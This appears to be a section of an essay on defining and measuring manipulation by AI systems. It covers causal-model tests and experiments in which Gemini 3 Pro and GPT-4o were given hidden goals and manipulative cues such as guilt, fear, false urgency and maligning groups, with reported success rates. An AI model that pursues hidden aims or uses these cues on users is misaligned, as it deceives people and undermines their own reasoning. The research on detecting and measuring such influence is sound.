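Carroll and colleagues give an argument that applies to every possible purely structural test. They take the model in which a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and use it to describe a different situation. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

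Her ratings have the same numbers as Bob's, and each action has the same effect on the person's state. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A purely structural test gives the same verdict on two models that differ only in the names of their parts.
2. Bob's model and Diana's differ only in this way.
3. Showing Bob conspiracy theories is objectionable, but nudging Diana is welcome.
4. Therefore the test gives the wrong verdict on at least one of them.

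The third step is open to doubt. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the trainer may be paternalistic, since Diana may have good reason to want to be left alone. Someone who thinks the trainer is paternalistic can treat the two cases alike and reject the argument, but would then need to object to every story that fits the numbers, including one where Diana's doctor has told her she must exercise.

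The argument directly defeats the endorsement tests, because Bob and Diana both refuse beforehand and approve afterwards. It also defeats the intention test if the two systems have the same objective. It does not yet defeat the evidence and disclosure tests, because the model has no variable for deliberation or for what the person knows about the agent.

### Adding deliberation and disclosure

One can reply that the model is too coarse. Suppose Bob would reject the theories if he knew the system had picked them to keep him watching, whereas Diana exercises even though she knows what her trainer is doing. Once the model includes a variable for disclosure, the two cases have different structures, and the disclosure test forbids the theories and allows the nudge. A variable for deliberation would help less, because a nudge that works by getting Diana moving may also bypass her assessment of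 the evidence.

Carroll and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that one could call their model incomplete, but expect that designers will find it very hard to elicit everything morally relevant from people and include it in a model. A designer could therefore still learn the same model for two cases that deserve opposite verdicts.

The choice of variables can also determine the verdict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Someone can divert it onto a loop of track, where it will stop because it hits a man. The person who diverts it counts as intending the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but counts as intending the death if one variable covers both.

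Ana's warning has the same structure. If the model has a variable for her belief that the refrigerator is failing, and this belief causes both the repair and her fear, then the assistant intends the belief, and the fear is a side effect. If the model instead uses a single variable, her alarm, for both the belief and the fear, then the assistant intends to alarm her, even though the situation is the same. The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the modeller considers. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays well and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both results, but compared with taking an equally well-paid job, he intends only to impress her.

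*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* adds that nobody knows how to cleanly separate a person's beliefs, her preferences and the AI system, and that an AI system may not represent them separately.

These problems are less serious for disclosure than for deliberation. Deciding whether fear is part of Ana's deliberation or bypasses it first requires a view about when fear is reasonable. But researchers can test whether an influence survives disclosure by running the same conversation with and without the disclosure, without first deciding whether the influence is manipulation. They still have to decide what to disclose and why survival should matter.

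Even a causal model with a variable for disclosure can fit two cases that people may judge differently. Suppose the assistant reminds Ana that her staff worked through their holiday, to make her feel guilty enough to give them an evening off. She knows why it reminded her, and the reminder works anyway. Many people would call the reminder fair if she had pressed them to work, but a guilt trip if they had asked for the extra shifts and received double pay. A more detailed model could record who asked for the shifts, but only someone with a view about what employers owe their staff would know to include that.

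So choosing the variables assumes part of the answer. We can use causal structure to determine which paths an influence takes and whether it would survive a change such as disclosure, but not which paths are legitimate.

### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, measured manipulation without settling these questions. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on which of two supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

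- a conversation with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative cues;
- a conversation with the same model, which had the hidden goal but no instruction to use those cues, and which was told not to deceive or invent misinformation;
- a set of cards with one-sided information and no AI.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or by donating or investing bonus money. They learned at the end that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

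The researchers measured outcomes by these changes in opinion and behaviour. Among participants who at first disagreed with the side that the model or the cards favoured, the following shares changed sides:

| Condition | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to use manipulative cues | 49% | 65% | 55% |
| Model given only the goal | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| Information cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |

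In public policy and finance, both versions of the model changed significantly more minds than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In health, only the model told to manipulate changed significantly more minds than the cards. The effects on spending were smaller. In finance, 62 per cent of participants invested their bonus after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 52 per cent after reading the cards. Donations and supplement purchases did not differ significantly between conditions. Results also varied by country, with India differing most from the other two.

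To measure the process, the researchers checked the model's replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning another group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, social pressure, and false urgency. The model used at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to use them and in 8.8 per cent when given only the goal, but it changed about as many minds in both conditions.

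Participants changed their views less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned a group or raised doubts about the participants' surroundings. These correlations do not show what effect the cues had. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

The study measures process and outcome separately. But its process measure describes the model's words, not how they changed anyone's mind. A participant might ignore a false promise and be convinced by a sound argument in the same reply. The outcome measure counts every change of opinion, including changes that result from good reasons, so the researchers call it persuasive efficacy.

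The list of cues itself involves judgements. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so Ana's true warning would not count. An appeal to guilt counts if it makes someone feel that she has done wrong, whether or not she has. Selecting facts is not on the list, and since the cards were one-sided too, the comparison cannot show how much one-sidedness matters. A language model counted the cues. It was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of difficult ones.

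Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between manipulative language and its effects. In their study, 1,035 people sought everyday advice from GPT-4o. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as making the user dependent on it) or beneficial. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation did not track how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that directly predicted the change in belief did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5.

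Neither manipulative wording nor a changed opinion is therefore enough to show that an influence bypassed someone's reasoning. A better experiment would change one causal path at a time. It could give some participants the same arguments without the flattery or threats. It could also give Smith and colleagues' disclosures both to people with honest advisers and to people with manipulative ones.
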